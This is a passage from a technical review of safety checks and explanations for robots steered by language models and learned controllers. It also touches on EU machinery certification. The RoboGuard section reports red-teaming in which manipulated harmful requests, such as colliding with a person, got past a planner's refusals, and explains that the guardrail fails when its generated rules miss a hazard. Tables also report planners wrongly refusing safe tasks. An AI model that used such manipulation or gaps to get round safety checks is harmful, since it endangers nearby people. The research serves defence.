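Wu and colleagues tested VIRF only in simulation, on 210 tasks in 28 kitchens. They took the tasks from an existing benchmark, SafeAgentBench, which they corrected first. For example, they relabelled microwaving whole potatoes as unsafe because steam can make them explode. In the main test, a person had checked and corrected the facts about each scene, so the results don't include errors in perception.

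All the methods below used Gemini 2.5 as the planner:

| Method | Final plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Planner with chain of thought | 9.8% | 59.1% | 14.4% |
| Planner with a second language model as critic | 7.6% | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| Planner with all the rules in its instructions | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
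| Chain-of-thought planner with one VIRF report | 0.0% | 76.8% | 14.4% |
| VIRF without explanations | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

VIRF needed an average of 1.1 rounds of correction on the tasks it completed safely. The tasks it abandoned may have needed more.

The most interesting comparison is between the last two rows. Without explanations, the planner learned only that its plan was invalid. It was just as safe as the full version but completed fewer tasks and refused a third of the safe ones. This is good evidence that explaining a symbolic check can make a robot more useful. But the full report also identifies the failed step and suggests a correction, so the comparison doesn't show which part helped. A planner that received the suggestion without the reasons might have done equally well, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

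A single report was almost as effective as the whole loop. However, the single-report planner had an unfair advantage, because the researchers gave it a report only for tasks it had previously failed, including safe tasks it had refused. A robot in a real kitchen would have no record of which refusals were mistakes.

Putting all the rules in the planner's instructions also removed most of the hazards. The remaining 0.9% amounts to one or two plans, which is weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that giving a planner the rules is insufficient and that active verification is required. A better argument for verification is that a language model may overlook one rule in a long list, while the reasoner applies every rule every time.

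The 0% result also depends on the planner. With Qwen-72B, a weaker language model, VIRF completed 47.6% of tasks, compared with 32.0% for a chain-of-thought planner, but 1.3% of VIRF's final plans still contained a hazardous action. The checker rejects any plan that leads to an unsafe state under its rules, no matter which model wrote it. The remaining hazards must therefore be ones that the rules or the simulated effects of the actions don't cover. Qwen-7B, an even smaller model, completed no tasks with VIRF, so the planner has to be good enough to use the explanations.

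### Where the rules come from

Most of VIRF's rules come from about 40 safety documents, such as official food-safety guides and advice on preventing kitchen fires. A language model finds a relevant passage, drafts a formal rule and cites the sentences that support it. Three experts reviewed 124 of these drafts in two days. They accepted 63 as they were, corrected 29 and discarded 32. Some drafts were too general, such as a rule about liquids that should have covered only flammable ones.

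With these citations, an inspector could trace a rejected step to a rule and the rule to a sentence in a safety guide, then judge whether the formal rule has the same meaning as the sentence. None of the explanation methods for neural networks offers anything comparable.

But with only the 92 rules from documents, 11.0% of the final plans in the test were hazardous, hardly fewer than with no checker. With only the handwritten rules, 1.0% were hazardous. These rules forbid the robot to throw, drop, break or dirty anything, and about 45% of the hazards in the benchmark come from simple actions, mainly these four.

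Wu and colleagues describe the handwritten rules as general common sense and not fitted to the test, but that is hard to accept for all of them, since one forbids running a coffee machine with a tomato in it. They also give the number of rules as 13 in one place and 30 in another, while the list itself has 23. The 0% most likely arises because a short list of rules happens to cover this benchmark well. A workshop would need its own list, and nobody would know at first what was missing from it.

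Some of the document rules couldn't have mattered in the simulator. Fifteen are about food contamination, for instance from a knife that has touched raw meat, but the simulator has no raw meat. Wu and colleagues therefore tested a few hazards with computer-generated pictures. In one, bottles of ammonia and bleach stand next to a dirty sink, and the instruction is to clean the sink with the available cleaners. The planner by itself produced a plan that used both bottles, while VIRF refused the task because together they can produce toxic gas.

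Rules can also be too strict. One of the handwritten rules classifies any microwave with a mug in it as dangerous, because some mugs have metal parts. A robot that followed this rule couldn't warm up coffee in an ordinary ceramic mug. The explanation would correctly name the rule, so the user could at least see that the rule was the problem.

### Facts that the checker can't question

Wu and colleagues measured perception separately on 30 scenes by comparing the detected objects with the simulator's list. Their three-stage method scored 76.3% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented objects, compared with 35.8% for a method that used a conventional object detector for the first stage. Their method took almost three minutes per scene.

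The score covers only the names of objects. The microwave rule also depends on what an object is made of and whether the microwave is on, and there is no separate figure for how often the system gets those right. It is therefore difficult to estimate how many hazardous plans VIRF would approve if no one corrected the facts.

Another test put deliberate errors into the facts for three scenes: a plate was described as both plastic and metallic, a cleaning fluid had an unknown composition, and a knife was missing. VIRF avoided a hazardous plan in every trial, usually by asking the user. These errors are relatively easy to handle because each leaves a contradiction or a gap. If the camera system confidently labelled a metal bowl as ceramic, the facts would contain neither, and the checker would approve the plan. Wu and colleagues point out that a vision-language model may confuse clear plastic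 with glass, which tolerates much more heat.

VIRF also does not represent how an action is carried out. In its model, pouring soup from a pot into a bowl always puts the soup in the bowl, so a plan can pass even if the arm is likely to spill hot soup on someone. The checker establishes only that no unsafe state defined in the rules follows from the listed facts and the assumed effects of the actions. Checking a step takes one to two seconds, which is fine before a task starts but far too slow to replace the braking rule at the bench.

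### RoboGuard and rules written for the scene

VIRF uses the same safety rules in every kitchen. RoboGuard (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*) has a language model write specific rules for each scene. The designer provides only general rules in ordinary language. In the experiments, these rules told the robot to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay away from hazardous areas.

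The robot keeps a map of regions and the objects in them. A second language model, separate from the planner, reads the general rules and the map and translates them into linear temporal logic. This logic adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The specification for the bench uses "always". The second model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so they can't make it drop a rule.

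Suppose the map shows a chemical spill in region 2. The model could then write

always ¬goto(region 2),

which means that the robot must never go there. If there are several rules, the full specification is φ_safe = φ_1 ∧ φ_2 ∧ … ∧ φ_n, so a plan has to satisfy all of them.

The software turns this formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. Each action in the plan moves the automaton to its next state. If the plan is to visit region 1 and then region 2, the first action leaves the automaton in an accepting state and the second moves it to a rejecting one. The robot carries out a plan only if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Otherwise, the system falls back on the safety specification.

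Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. However, the guarantee covers only the rules that a language model has just written. If the model overlooks the spill, φ_safe contains no rule about region 2, and the robot can drive through the chemicals while still satisfying φ_safe. The researchers acknowledge that safety depends on whether the inferred specification matches what the designer means by safety.

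Researchers tested RoboGuard with 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, in three kinds of simulated environment. The GPT-4o planner refused almost all of the requests when they were stated directly. When the researchers manipulated the requests, the success rate of the harmful requests rose to as much as 92.3%, and RoboGuard reduced it to 2.3%. With full access to RoboGuard's internal state, the researchers could raise the rate to 5.2%. The robot completed all ten safe tasks with and without RoboGuard.

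Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard on a physical robot, a four-wheeled Clearpath Jackal. All 35 manipulated requests succeeded without RoboGuard, and none did with it. They think the result was better than in simulation because they could create harder situations in simulation.

Since the automaton enforces the formula correctly, the researchers attribute the failures to missing or unsuitable rules. For example, the language model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool, and this safety judgment is the part of the system that has no proof.

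The second model writes out its reasoning before it writes the formulas. Without this step, the share of harmful requests that succeeded in the office environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the researchers also made the model's output more random. Ravichandran and colleagues say that the written reasoning also makes the system somewhat easier to interpret. The experiment shows that the reasoning improves the rules, but it does not show that the reasoning fully explains how the model produced them. In Young's experiments, a hint could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

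An inspector would do better to read the formula, because that is what the automaton enforces. To find a missing rule, she would have to compare the formula with the map, which is feasible for a room with ten objects but tedious for an office park. In the published tests, however, nobody used the formula or the reasoning to understand the robot.

The map also has to be up to date. In one physical test, the robot was told to find a person and collide with them. Its map was empty at first, so RoboGuard allowed it to explore. Once the map contained a person, RoboGuard correctly added a rule that kept the robot from approaching. This kind of rule therefore cannot protect a worker until she is on the robot's map.

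### Checking where the robot could end up

RoboGuard's guarantees apply to the list of named actions in a plan. For example, it can guarantee that a plan never contains "go to region 2", but the robot may still skid into region 2 on its way somewhere else. Ruling this out requires a proof about the robot's movement.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal safety guarantee for robots that a language model steers directly. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, distance readings and goal, and outputs speeds and turning rates for the next few steps. Before the robot moves, a safety filter calculates every position the robot could reach with those commands.

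The robot's state x_k at step k changes according to

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + w_k,

where u_k is the command and w_k is noise of limited size. Nobody needs to know the function f. The researchers recorded 600 steps of the robot moving in an empty space, and the filter fits a linear model M to these data for each planned step. It then enlarges the result to allow for everything the linear model could get wrong:

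next set = M(current set, command) + W + Z_L + Z_ε.

Here W covers the noise, Z_L covers the linear model's largest errors on the recorded data, and Z_ε covers situations between the recorded ones. Adding two sets means adding every element of one to every element of the other.

Suppose a robot moving along a line is at 1.00 m, give or take 0.02 m. It plans three steps of 0.10 m, and the three error terms together add 0.03 m of uncertainty in each direction per step. After three steps the robot is near 1.30 m, with an uncertainty of 0.02 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.11 m, so it could be anywhere from 1.19 m to 1.41 m. If a box begins at 1.40 m, the filter has to change the plan. With steps of 0.09 m, the robot could get no further than 1.38 m, and the plan would pass.

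The filter searches for such a change by gradually adjusting the commands in the direction that moves the set away from the obstacle. If it can't find a safe plan in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which always ends with a stop.

Hafez and colleagues prove that a robot which starts safely will remain safe under this scheme. The proof assumes that:

- obstacles don't move while the robot is driving;
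- the robot can sense all of them instantly;
- it can brake to a stop within a known number of steps and stay there;
- the noise stays within its limits;
- the recorded data are sufficient to bound how sharply the robot's behaviour can change.

The first assumption does not hold at the bench, because a worker's hand is a moving obstacle. Hafez and colleagues suggest combining their method with existing ones for moving obstacles. The last assumption is easier to overlook. An arm recorded with an empty gripper will move differently when it is holding a heavy tool, so the calculated sets may be too small.

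They tested the filter on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a space with cubic obstacles and in a furnished house. They also ran it on a physical JetRacer, a small car, in a laboratory with ten motion-capture cameras. They report no collisions but don't say how many runs they made. Each update took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds to calculate, depending on the number of obstacles and planned steps. The language model was slower, producing at most about 1.5 updates per second.

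This system has a guarantee about physical movement, which VIRF and RoboGuard lack, but its filter corrects commands without giving a reason. The researchers leave sending such feedback to the language model for future work. The filter already has the information it would need. In the example, it could report that the robot might reach 1.41 m at the third step and that the box begins at 1.40 m. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a planner could use this kind of information, and it would be just as useful to a person wondering why the robot had slowed down.

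### Explaining broken rules in camera images

*Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, by De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman, describes a system that generates explanations for people. The system doesn't use a language model to plan, so it is useful mainly for comparison. A neural network divides each camera image into regions such as robot, wall and restricted zone. The software then converts these regions into three-part facts, such as (robot, inside, restricted zone).

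The system checks the facts with SHACL (the Shapes Constraint Language), a standard language for describing what a set of linked facts must look like. It has 14 such descriptions, some about position, such as being inside a restricted zone, and others about motion, such as driving faster than 0.5 m/s in a caution zone.

For every violation, the software fills in a text template. A factual explanation gives the broken rule and the facts that broke it. A contrastive explanation gives the smallest change to the facts that would satisfy all the rules. These explanations are faithful to the check because they come from the rules and facts it used. They also form a log that an auditor could read after an incident.

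Such an explanation can still suggest a change that leaves the robot in violation of a rule. In the published example, a robot has entered a restricted zone at 1.28 m/s, and according to the explanation, slowing to 0.5 m/s or less would satisfy a particular rule. But another rule forbids the robot to be in a restricted zone at any speed, so the explanation does not meet the definition of a contrastive explanation that De Gasperis and colleagues give.

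The system's test for whether a robot is in a zone also has a problem. It divides the area where the robot and the zone overlap in the image by the total area they cover together, and reports a violation if the ratio exceeds a threshold. A robot that covers 1,000 pixels and is completely inside a zone of 100,000 pixels gets a ratio of 1,000/100,000, or 0.01. If the same robot is half inside a zone of 2,000 pixels, the ratio is 500/2,500, or 0.2. The test can therefore miss a robot in the middle of a large zone while catching one at the edge of a small zone. Dividing by the robot's own area would avoid this.

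De Gasperis and colleagues tested the system on about 25,000 recorded images, not on a robot. A route planner that used the checked facts stayed farther from restricted zones, raising the minimum distance from 4.2 to 4.8 pixels, but the violation rate stayed at 11.8%. The team says this is expected, because both planners were evaluated on the same set of trajectories and the rules aren't sensitive to such small differences in distance. Checking the rules took under 10 milliseconds per query, which is fast enough for a moving robot.

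The check shows whether the facts from an image satisfy the rules. It doesn't prove anything about where the robot will be next, so it isn't a safety guarantee in the sense used here. The researchers also didn't test whether people understood the explanations or could use them.

### Two earlier proposals with knowledge graphs

Khan and colleagues' review cites two older attempts to use knowledge graphs to make robots that use language models safer. In *Safety Control of Service Robots with LLMs and Embodied Knowledge Graphs* (2024), Qi and colleagues give the language model fixed instructions meant to produce safe and precise responses. Their system then checks these responses against a knowledge graph of safety information before the robot acts. In *How Can LLMs and Knowledge Graphs Contribute to Robot Safety?* (2024), Althobaiti and colleagues check code that ChatGPT wrote for a simulated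 drone. Their checker is also a language model, which they adapted with a few examples and supplied with drone regulations from a knowledge graph.

Both are better described as "symbolic reasoning layers", a phrase in Khan and colleagues' summary table, than as "symbolic safety guarantees". A knowledge graph can supply the right regulation, but a language model may still misapply it.

### What the explanations are about

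The four main systems match the three readings of Khan and colleagues' proposal only in part:

| System | What the explanation is about | What the check establishes | Who could use the explanation | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIRF | The rule and facts behind a rejection | No listed hazard follows from the assumed facts | The planner (tested), a user or inspector | Explaining the guarantee |
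| RoboGuard | How a language model arrived at the rules | The plan satisfies those rules | An engineer | Explanation and guarantee side by side |
| Reachability analysis | Nothing | The robot avoids static obstacles, under the stated assumptions | Nobody | Guarantee only |
| SHACL navigation | The broken rule, the facts and a possible change | Whether the facts from an image satisfy the rules | An auditor | Explaining a check, without a guarantee |

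RoboGuard would move into the first group if it showed people the formulas instead of the reasoning that led to them. No system in the table fits the second reading, which was to prove that an explanation of the language model is true. This is unsurprising, since the methods for proving explanations still don't work well on networks far smaller than GPT-4o.

In VIRF and the SHACL system, the explanation comes from the checker, so it can be exact, like the braking rule on the worker's screen. But much of the safety reasoning then happens outside the generative model. VIRF's planner can propose any action, and whether it rates putting a metal pot in a microwave as safe has no effect on the verdict. RoboGuard leaves more of the reasoning to a generative model, which has to identify that a hammer could hurt somebody, and RoboGuard's theorem doesn't cover that step.

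The difference matters most to a user when the robot refuses a harmless task. If VIRF's planner gives up on heating the soup, the report explains what was wrong with its last plan, but not why the planner stopped instead of trying the glass bowl on the counter.

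## Robots with learned controllers, perception and grasping

A language-model planner produces a short list of named actions that a checker can go through one by one. The parts of a robot that steer its limbs, recognise a knife or choose a grip instead turn sensor readings into numbers many times a second. Researchers have also tried to make these parts explainable and safe. In the attempt closest to Khan and colleagues' proposal, robots and a person carried furniture together.

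### A tree proposes and a filter corrects

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, study three robots that carry one large object through narrow passages. Each robot's own decision tree proposes a command, and a filter based on control barrier functions corrects the commands before the robots move.

At each branch, the tree compares a weighted sum of the robot's observations with a threshold. The leaf at the end of the path contains a short formula that gives the forward movement, sideways movement and turn. An engineer can trace every proposed action through the tree, although a weighted sum of many observations is harder to understand than a condition like "distance below 5 m".

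The filter considers all the robots' proposals together and finds the nearest combination that meets every safety condition. If one of the carriers is a person, the filter treats that person's measured movement as fixed and adjusts only the robots' proposals.

This correction makes the tree a poor account of what the robot does. If the tree commands a speed of 0.5 and the filter lowers it to 0.3, the path through the tree correctly explains the 0.5 but not the robot's actual speed. The conditions also link the carriers, so a robot may swerve because of the output of its partner's tree, and its own tree has no record of that output. A complete explanation would also need the filter's active constraints, but the decision traces that Li and colleagues publish cover only the tree.

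The filter also gets in the way of training. If it turns both 0.5 and 0.45 into 0.3, the robot moves identically and earns the same reward, so the tree has no reason to propose the safer speed. During training, Li and colleagues therefore put a softer correction in front of the exact filter. For a proposal p and a limit of 0.3, it chooses the speed a that minimises

½(a − p)² + ½κ max(0, a − 0.3)².

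Above the limit, the solution is a = (p + 0.3κ)/(1 + κ). With κ = 3, a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.35 and a proposal of 0.45 becomes 0.3375. The difference between the proposals shrinks to a quarter but doesn't vanish, so the training signal still reaches the tree. Another addition adjusts each robot's learning steps to suit the team as a whole. After training, the researchers remove both additions, leaving only the trees and the exact filter.

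They tested the system in nine simulated scenarios:

| Method | Success | Collision steps per 1,000 | Dropped loads | Proposals that broke a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% | not reported |
| Filter only | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% | 24.2% |
| Filter and team adjustment | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| Filter and soft correction | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| SAGE (all three) | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% | 14.2% |

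The 71.0% and the 0.5 are consistent with the results for the individual scenarios. SAGE's lead of 3.7 points over the unfiltered robots is small compared with the variation between runs, so it's safer to say SAGE recovers the performance lost to the filter. Most of the drop in collisions from 1.9 to 0.5 comes from one L-shaped corridor. Without that corridor, the averages are about 0.9 and 0.4.

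Li and colleagues also report that the soft correction, without the team adjustment, reduces violations by 48.8% and the size of the filter's corrections by 85.2%. Judging by the table, the full system reduces violations by 41%. The 85.2% seems to overstate the tree's improvement, because the soft correction does part of the filter's work during training. Once the researchers removed the soft correction, the filter's average correction was 0.13 instead of 0.21, a reduction of 38%. The tree proposed a movement that broke a condition, and that the robot therefore did not make, on 21% of steps instead of 29%.

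As is usual for such guarantees, this one holds only if a safe combination of commands exists and the model that predicts the next step is accurate to within a known margin. Li and colleagues do not claim safety without such a margin, and they attribute the remaining collisions to this limit. Adding the filter also more than doubled dropped loads, and even with SAGE they were more common than with no filter. Collision counts can miss the resulting injuries, such as a worker's foot broken by a falling table.

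In the physical trials, two Unitree G1 humanoids and a person carried a board four times in each of two formations while cameras tracked their movements. A run took about two minutes, and the carriers stayed at least 9 cm from the obstacles. Li and colleagues didn't test another method for comparison or report a success or collision rate for these trials. The trials show that the system works on real robots, but not that its collision rate would be the same as in simulation.

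### A safe region and a rule that approximates it

SAGE explains the proposal, while its guarantee applies to the executed command. A simulation study of robot navigation also separates explanation from guarantee, but its explanation is a simplified version of what the guarantee covers.

Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues, in *Ensuring Safe Social Navigation via Explainable Probabilistic and Conformal Safety Regions*, simulated 20 small robots that cross each other's paths and steer roughly as pedestrians do. Three settings control their behaviour. The safety margin σ is the distance a robot tries to keep, a larger η makes it slow down earlier near obstacles, and a smaller τ makes it react faster. The researchers ran 10,000 five-minute simulations with random settings and counted a combination as safe if no robots collided.

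A classifier drew a curved boundary around the settings it predicted to be safe. The researchers then shrank this region until it contained fewer than 250 of the collision runs in a calibration set of 5,000 runs. According to the theorem they use, the following holds with a confidence of at least 99.9999%:

Pr(a random setting lies in the region and leads to a collision) ≤ 0.1.

The 250 runs are 5% of the calibration set, so half of the allowance protects against an unlucky sample. The limit of 0.1 is a share of all settings, inside and outside the region, so if the region contained half of all settings, up to one in five of the settings in it could lead to a collision.

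This guarantee is statistical and depends on future runs resembling the simulated ones, which had perfect sensors and no people. Narteni and colleagues also give a worst-case formula for the safety margin, under which simulated robots with perfect sensors never collide. The formula requires a margin of 14 to 38 cm, depending on τ, for robots only 8 cm across. The statistical approach allows some collisions, so its margins can be much smaller.

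In the test, the region included 84% of the safe settings and 7% of those that led to a collision. To make it readable, the researchers used Anchors, a post-hoc method that looks for short conditions under which a classifier's output almost always stays the same. They arrived at one rule:

σ > 0.07 m or τ ≤ 0.25 s.

Anyone can apply this rule, but it includes 21% of the settings that led to a collision, three times as many as the region does. The theorem also covers only the region, so an engineer who sets up robots by the rule has no guarantee. Narteni and colleagues call the result a "promising compromise" between safety and transparency, but this understates what the engineer gives up.

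The loss may be avoidable, because the theorem works for any classifier with an adjustable boundary. The researchers could apparently make the guarantee apply to the rule that people read by calibrating that rule directly, raising the 0.07 and lowering the 0.25 until few enough collision runs satisfied it.

They also trained two rule-based classifiers directly on the simulation data. One of the rules, which requires σ > 0.03, η > 0.25 and τ ≤ 0.63, covers 51% of the safe settings and only 1.8% of those that led to a collision. The post-hoc rule σ > 0.07 covers about as many safe settings (49%) but 8.6% of those that led to a collision. On a problem with three inputs, this supports Rudin's advice to use a readable model from the start. The support is only partial, because the full sets of directly learned rules included 16.6% and 27.5% of the settings that led to a collision, and they had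 no guarantee either.

### Learning what "close to a person" looks like

VIRF's checker had to accept the facts it received from a vision-language model as correct. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUPRO, a system that uses the safety rules to train the component that produces the facts.

People write the rules, for example that a scene is unsafe if the robot holds a sharp object and the object is close to a person. An object detector finds the objects in a camera image, and a small network gives each relevant fact a value between 0 and 1. If it gives 0.9 to "the robot is holding the scissors" and 0.8 to "the scissors are close to a person", the software multiplies the values and gets 0.72 for a violation. When several objects could break the same rule, the software takes roughly the highest result.

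All these steps are differentiable, so one label for the whole rule can train the network. If the label is "safe", training lowers the 0.9, the 0.8 or both. People therefore don't have to label every fact in every image. But because only the verdict is labelled, the network could get it right while "close" stands for something else, such as the presence of scissors anywhere in the picture. Ye and colleagues tested eight of the learned concepts separately and found NEUPRO more accurate than two vision-language models, but they used only five images for each concept.

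NEUPRO judged 92% of the scenes correctly across seven tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 55% and DeepSeek-VL2 48% with the rules in their instructions, though both were small versions and a larger model might do better. Black-box classifiers trained for one task at a time scored between 79% and 98%. NEUPRO matched or beat them on every task, so its readability did not reduce its accuracy here.

NEUPRO also made no errors in distinguishing a cup above a laptop from a towel above a laptop, or sharp objects near a person from blunt ones. People supply the background knowledge about which objects are hard or sharp, so NEUPRO could fail to flag a dangerous tool that is missing from the list.

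Ye and colleagues prove nothing about a robot's behaviour. Their experiments classify single still images, and no robot acted on the verdicts, although the paper's title mentions robot control and the researchers credit their system with strong support for verification in a comparison table. The explanation for a verdict is exact because the software calculates the verdict from the listed facts, but a network estimates those facts, and 8% of the verdicts were wrong. A still image also can't show whether the worker's hand is moving towards the blade or away from it, as the researchers acknowledge.

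### Choosing a safe grip

*Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria* (Farhad, Abuibaid and colleagues, 2025) covers a task from the bench, in which a UR5e arm picks up a tool and hands it to a worker. "Generative" here means that a network outputs a possible grip for every pixel of the image, not that it learns a probability distribution as the hand predictor does.

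One network finds the tools, and another proposes a position, angle and width for the gripper. An added layer in the grasping network extracts visual features and relates them to eight kinds of tool. The presence or absence of a feature can then rule out certain grips, so that the robot holds the tool more safely for the handover.

The arm picked up a tool in 81.4% of 70 attempts, not counting attempts that failed because the first network hadn't detected the tool properly. This figure measures gripping, not safety. Farhad and colleagues don't report how often the extra criterion prevented a dangerous handover, and they don't guarantee that it would.

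The knife, the file and the screwdriver activated similar features, which is a reason for doubt. The detector also sometimes confused similar-looking tools, including the knife and the file. The researchers say this didn't affect grasping, since the network proposes a grip for any object. That is fine for picking things up, but the grip success rate doesn't capture the problem of a worker reaching for a file and receiving a knife.

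Farhad and colleagues describe their layer as built-in explanation, but note that engineers can also add it to a finished network by freezing the original weights. That version looks more like a post-hoc method, and its features could show what the network has learned about tools without showing why it produced a particular grip.

### Looking inside models that turn words into movement

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the seal on the plate", and outputs the robot's movements directly. Developers usually build one by further training a vision-language model on recordings of robots. The model has no readable tree or list of facts, so explaining its output requires a post-hoc method.

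Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked at the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of such a model. The output of such a layer is a sum:

FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) w_i.

The vectors w_i are fixed after training, and the activation f_i(x) determines how strongly w_i counts for the input x. The researchers compared each vector with the model's vocabulary. If a vector's best matches are words like "slow" and "slowly", they take it to represent slowness.

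They examined ten vectors from each layer of the model π0, before and after its robot training. About the same share had a recognisable pattern of words both times, although the trained model outputs only movements. Robot training had turned less than a quarter of the vectors towards predicting actions.

A word pattern doesn't show that the robot uses the concept. To test whether it does, Häon and colleagues set the activations of 10 or 20 selected vectors in OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, to a fixed value and ran ten simulated tasks. The gripper moved on average 27.7% farther with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones, and up to 148.5% farther in some configurations. They describe the effect as consistent, but the lowest reported effect size is slightly below zero, so the effect was probably absent or reversed in at least one comparison. When they activated "up" vectors in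 all layers, the gripper rose by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.007 when they activated only those in the early layers.

They also tried to make a physical UR5 arm move higher or lower and faster or slower, and report that the method worked. They had first trained the model on recordings that contained all these variations without labels. The intervention therefore selected among movements the model had already learned.

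This is better evidence of faithfulness than most heat maps provide, because changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour, but it doesn't prove safety. If the rule at the bench limits the arm to 0.25 m/s near the worker, activating "slow" might reduce the arm's average speed and still let it exceed that limit. An experiment on ten tasks gives an average for those tasks, so it can't establish the upper limit that a proof needs for every situation it covers.

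Häon and colleagues studied individual vectors partly because the main alternative, the sparse autoencoder, needs a lot of data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applies this method to vision-language-action models and mentions earlier work that used it to find steering directions in the Magma model.

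The same paper used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. The probes recovered the link between the instruction and the scene with over 99% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the problem they were studying lay in the later steps that produce the action. An inspector could easily misread such a result, because a probe might show that a robot's model contains the information "a hand is in the way" even though the part that controls the arm doesn't use it.

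A sparse autoencoder can also score well on reconstruction yet lose information that the action depends on. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a study of five models in which Grant and colleagues found that averaging activations over all positions in the input caused this loss.

### A car that stopped for a different reason

In September 2026, engineers at the driving company Motional and researchers at MIT published a paper in *Nature* on the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), a system that explains a self-driving car's decisions while it drives. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained it on 130 million labelled driving scenes to recognise concepts such as "close to cyclist". They then placed it in the middle of an existing neural planner, so the last part of the planner has to use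 these concepts to choose a path.

This makes CW-Net a form of built-in interpretability, although it starts from a finished black box. The modified planner depends on the concepts it displays, but it is a new planner that imitates the original, so its explanations are less certain to be true of the original. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading algorithms by less than 1%. Tomov works at Motional and helped develop the system, and a small average difference doesn't rule out a large one in rare situations.

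In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. This explanation was faithful to the planner, so it revealed the planner's error about the road and helped the engineers find the fault.

In another test, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The display indicated that it hadn't. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. The driver became more cautious around cyclists, and a later analysis confirmed that his caution was justified.

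The cyclist test is the best example so far of what an explanation can add to a separate safety system. By preventing the collision, the braking system hid the planner's mistake. Without the display, the driver would have gone on trusting a planner that ignored cyclists. SAGE's filter could hide a bad proposal in the same way if nobody looked at the tree.

Larger online studies with non-experts, using driving situations from Las Vegas, also found that the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. One of the researchers told MIT News that CW-Net's design provides "certain guarantees around the explanations". These guarantee that the planner uses the displayed concepts, but don't limit how often the car will hit something.

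### Whether guarantees go with built-in interpretability

The systems in this section give more support to the expectation that post-hoc explanations mostly come without safety guarantees than to the expectation that robots with such guarantees mostly use built-in interpretability.

| System | What people can read | Type of explanation | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | The tree's proposal | Built in | Conditional, for the corrected command |
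| Social navigation | A rule for the settings | Post-hoc | Statistical, for the region but not the rule |
| NEUPRO | The facts and rule behind a verdict | Built in | None |
| Concept-based grasping | Visual features of tools | Built in, according to its developers | None |
| Steering of vision-language-action models | Concepts linked to internal vectors | Post-hoc | None |
| CW-Net | The concepts used by the planner | Built in | None |

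Of the four systems with built-in explanations, only SAGE has a guarantee, which comes from its filter rather than its trees. The filter would give the same guarantee under the same assumptions if Li and colleagues replaced the trees with black-box networks. Hafez and colleagues' filter works this way with a language model. The guarantees for robot movement all rely on an explicit model of how the robot moves rather than on a readable policy.

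Built-in interpretability matters when the proof is about the policy itself, as with the decision trees that Bastani and König and their colleagues verified. But those trees handled simple simulated tasks, and a filter is more practical for a robot with many joints.

No post-hoc explanation in the table has a guarantee of its own. Such explanations can have guarantees, however, because sufficient reasons are post-hoc and come with proofs. Six systems are a small sample, and researchers who study explanations may not have tried to prove anything.

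## What safety certification asks for and what explanations add

The researchers who built these robots chose their own tests, such as collisions per 1,000 steps or tasks completed in a simulated kitchen. A company that wants to sell a robot has to meet requirements that other people wrote and have evidence that it does. Khan and colleagues state that safety certification requires decisions that someone can trace and justify, which is only partly right for robots in the European Union.

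### Who decides, and on what evidence

Suppose a company buys an arm, a gripper and a camera and builds the bench from them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, an arm without a specific application is only partly completed machinery. The company that assembles the bench is the manufacturer of the finished machine, even if only its own staff will use it. It has to:

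1. define how people will use the machine, including foreseeable misuse;
2. identify the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be;
3. remove hazards by design where possible, protect people from the rest, and inform users of any remaining risk;
4. compile a technical file with the risk assessment, drawings, design calculations and test results;
5. assess whether the machine meets the legal requirements, declare that it does, and attach the CE marking.

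For most machines, the manufacturer makes this assessment alone. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six higher-risk categories of machine that a third party must assess. The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. The law therefore requires certification by an authorised body only for some robots, although a manufacturer can also choose to hire a test house.

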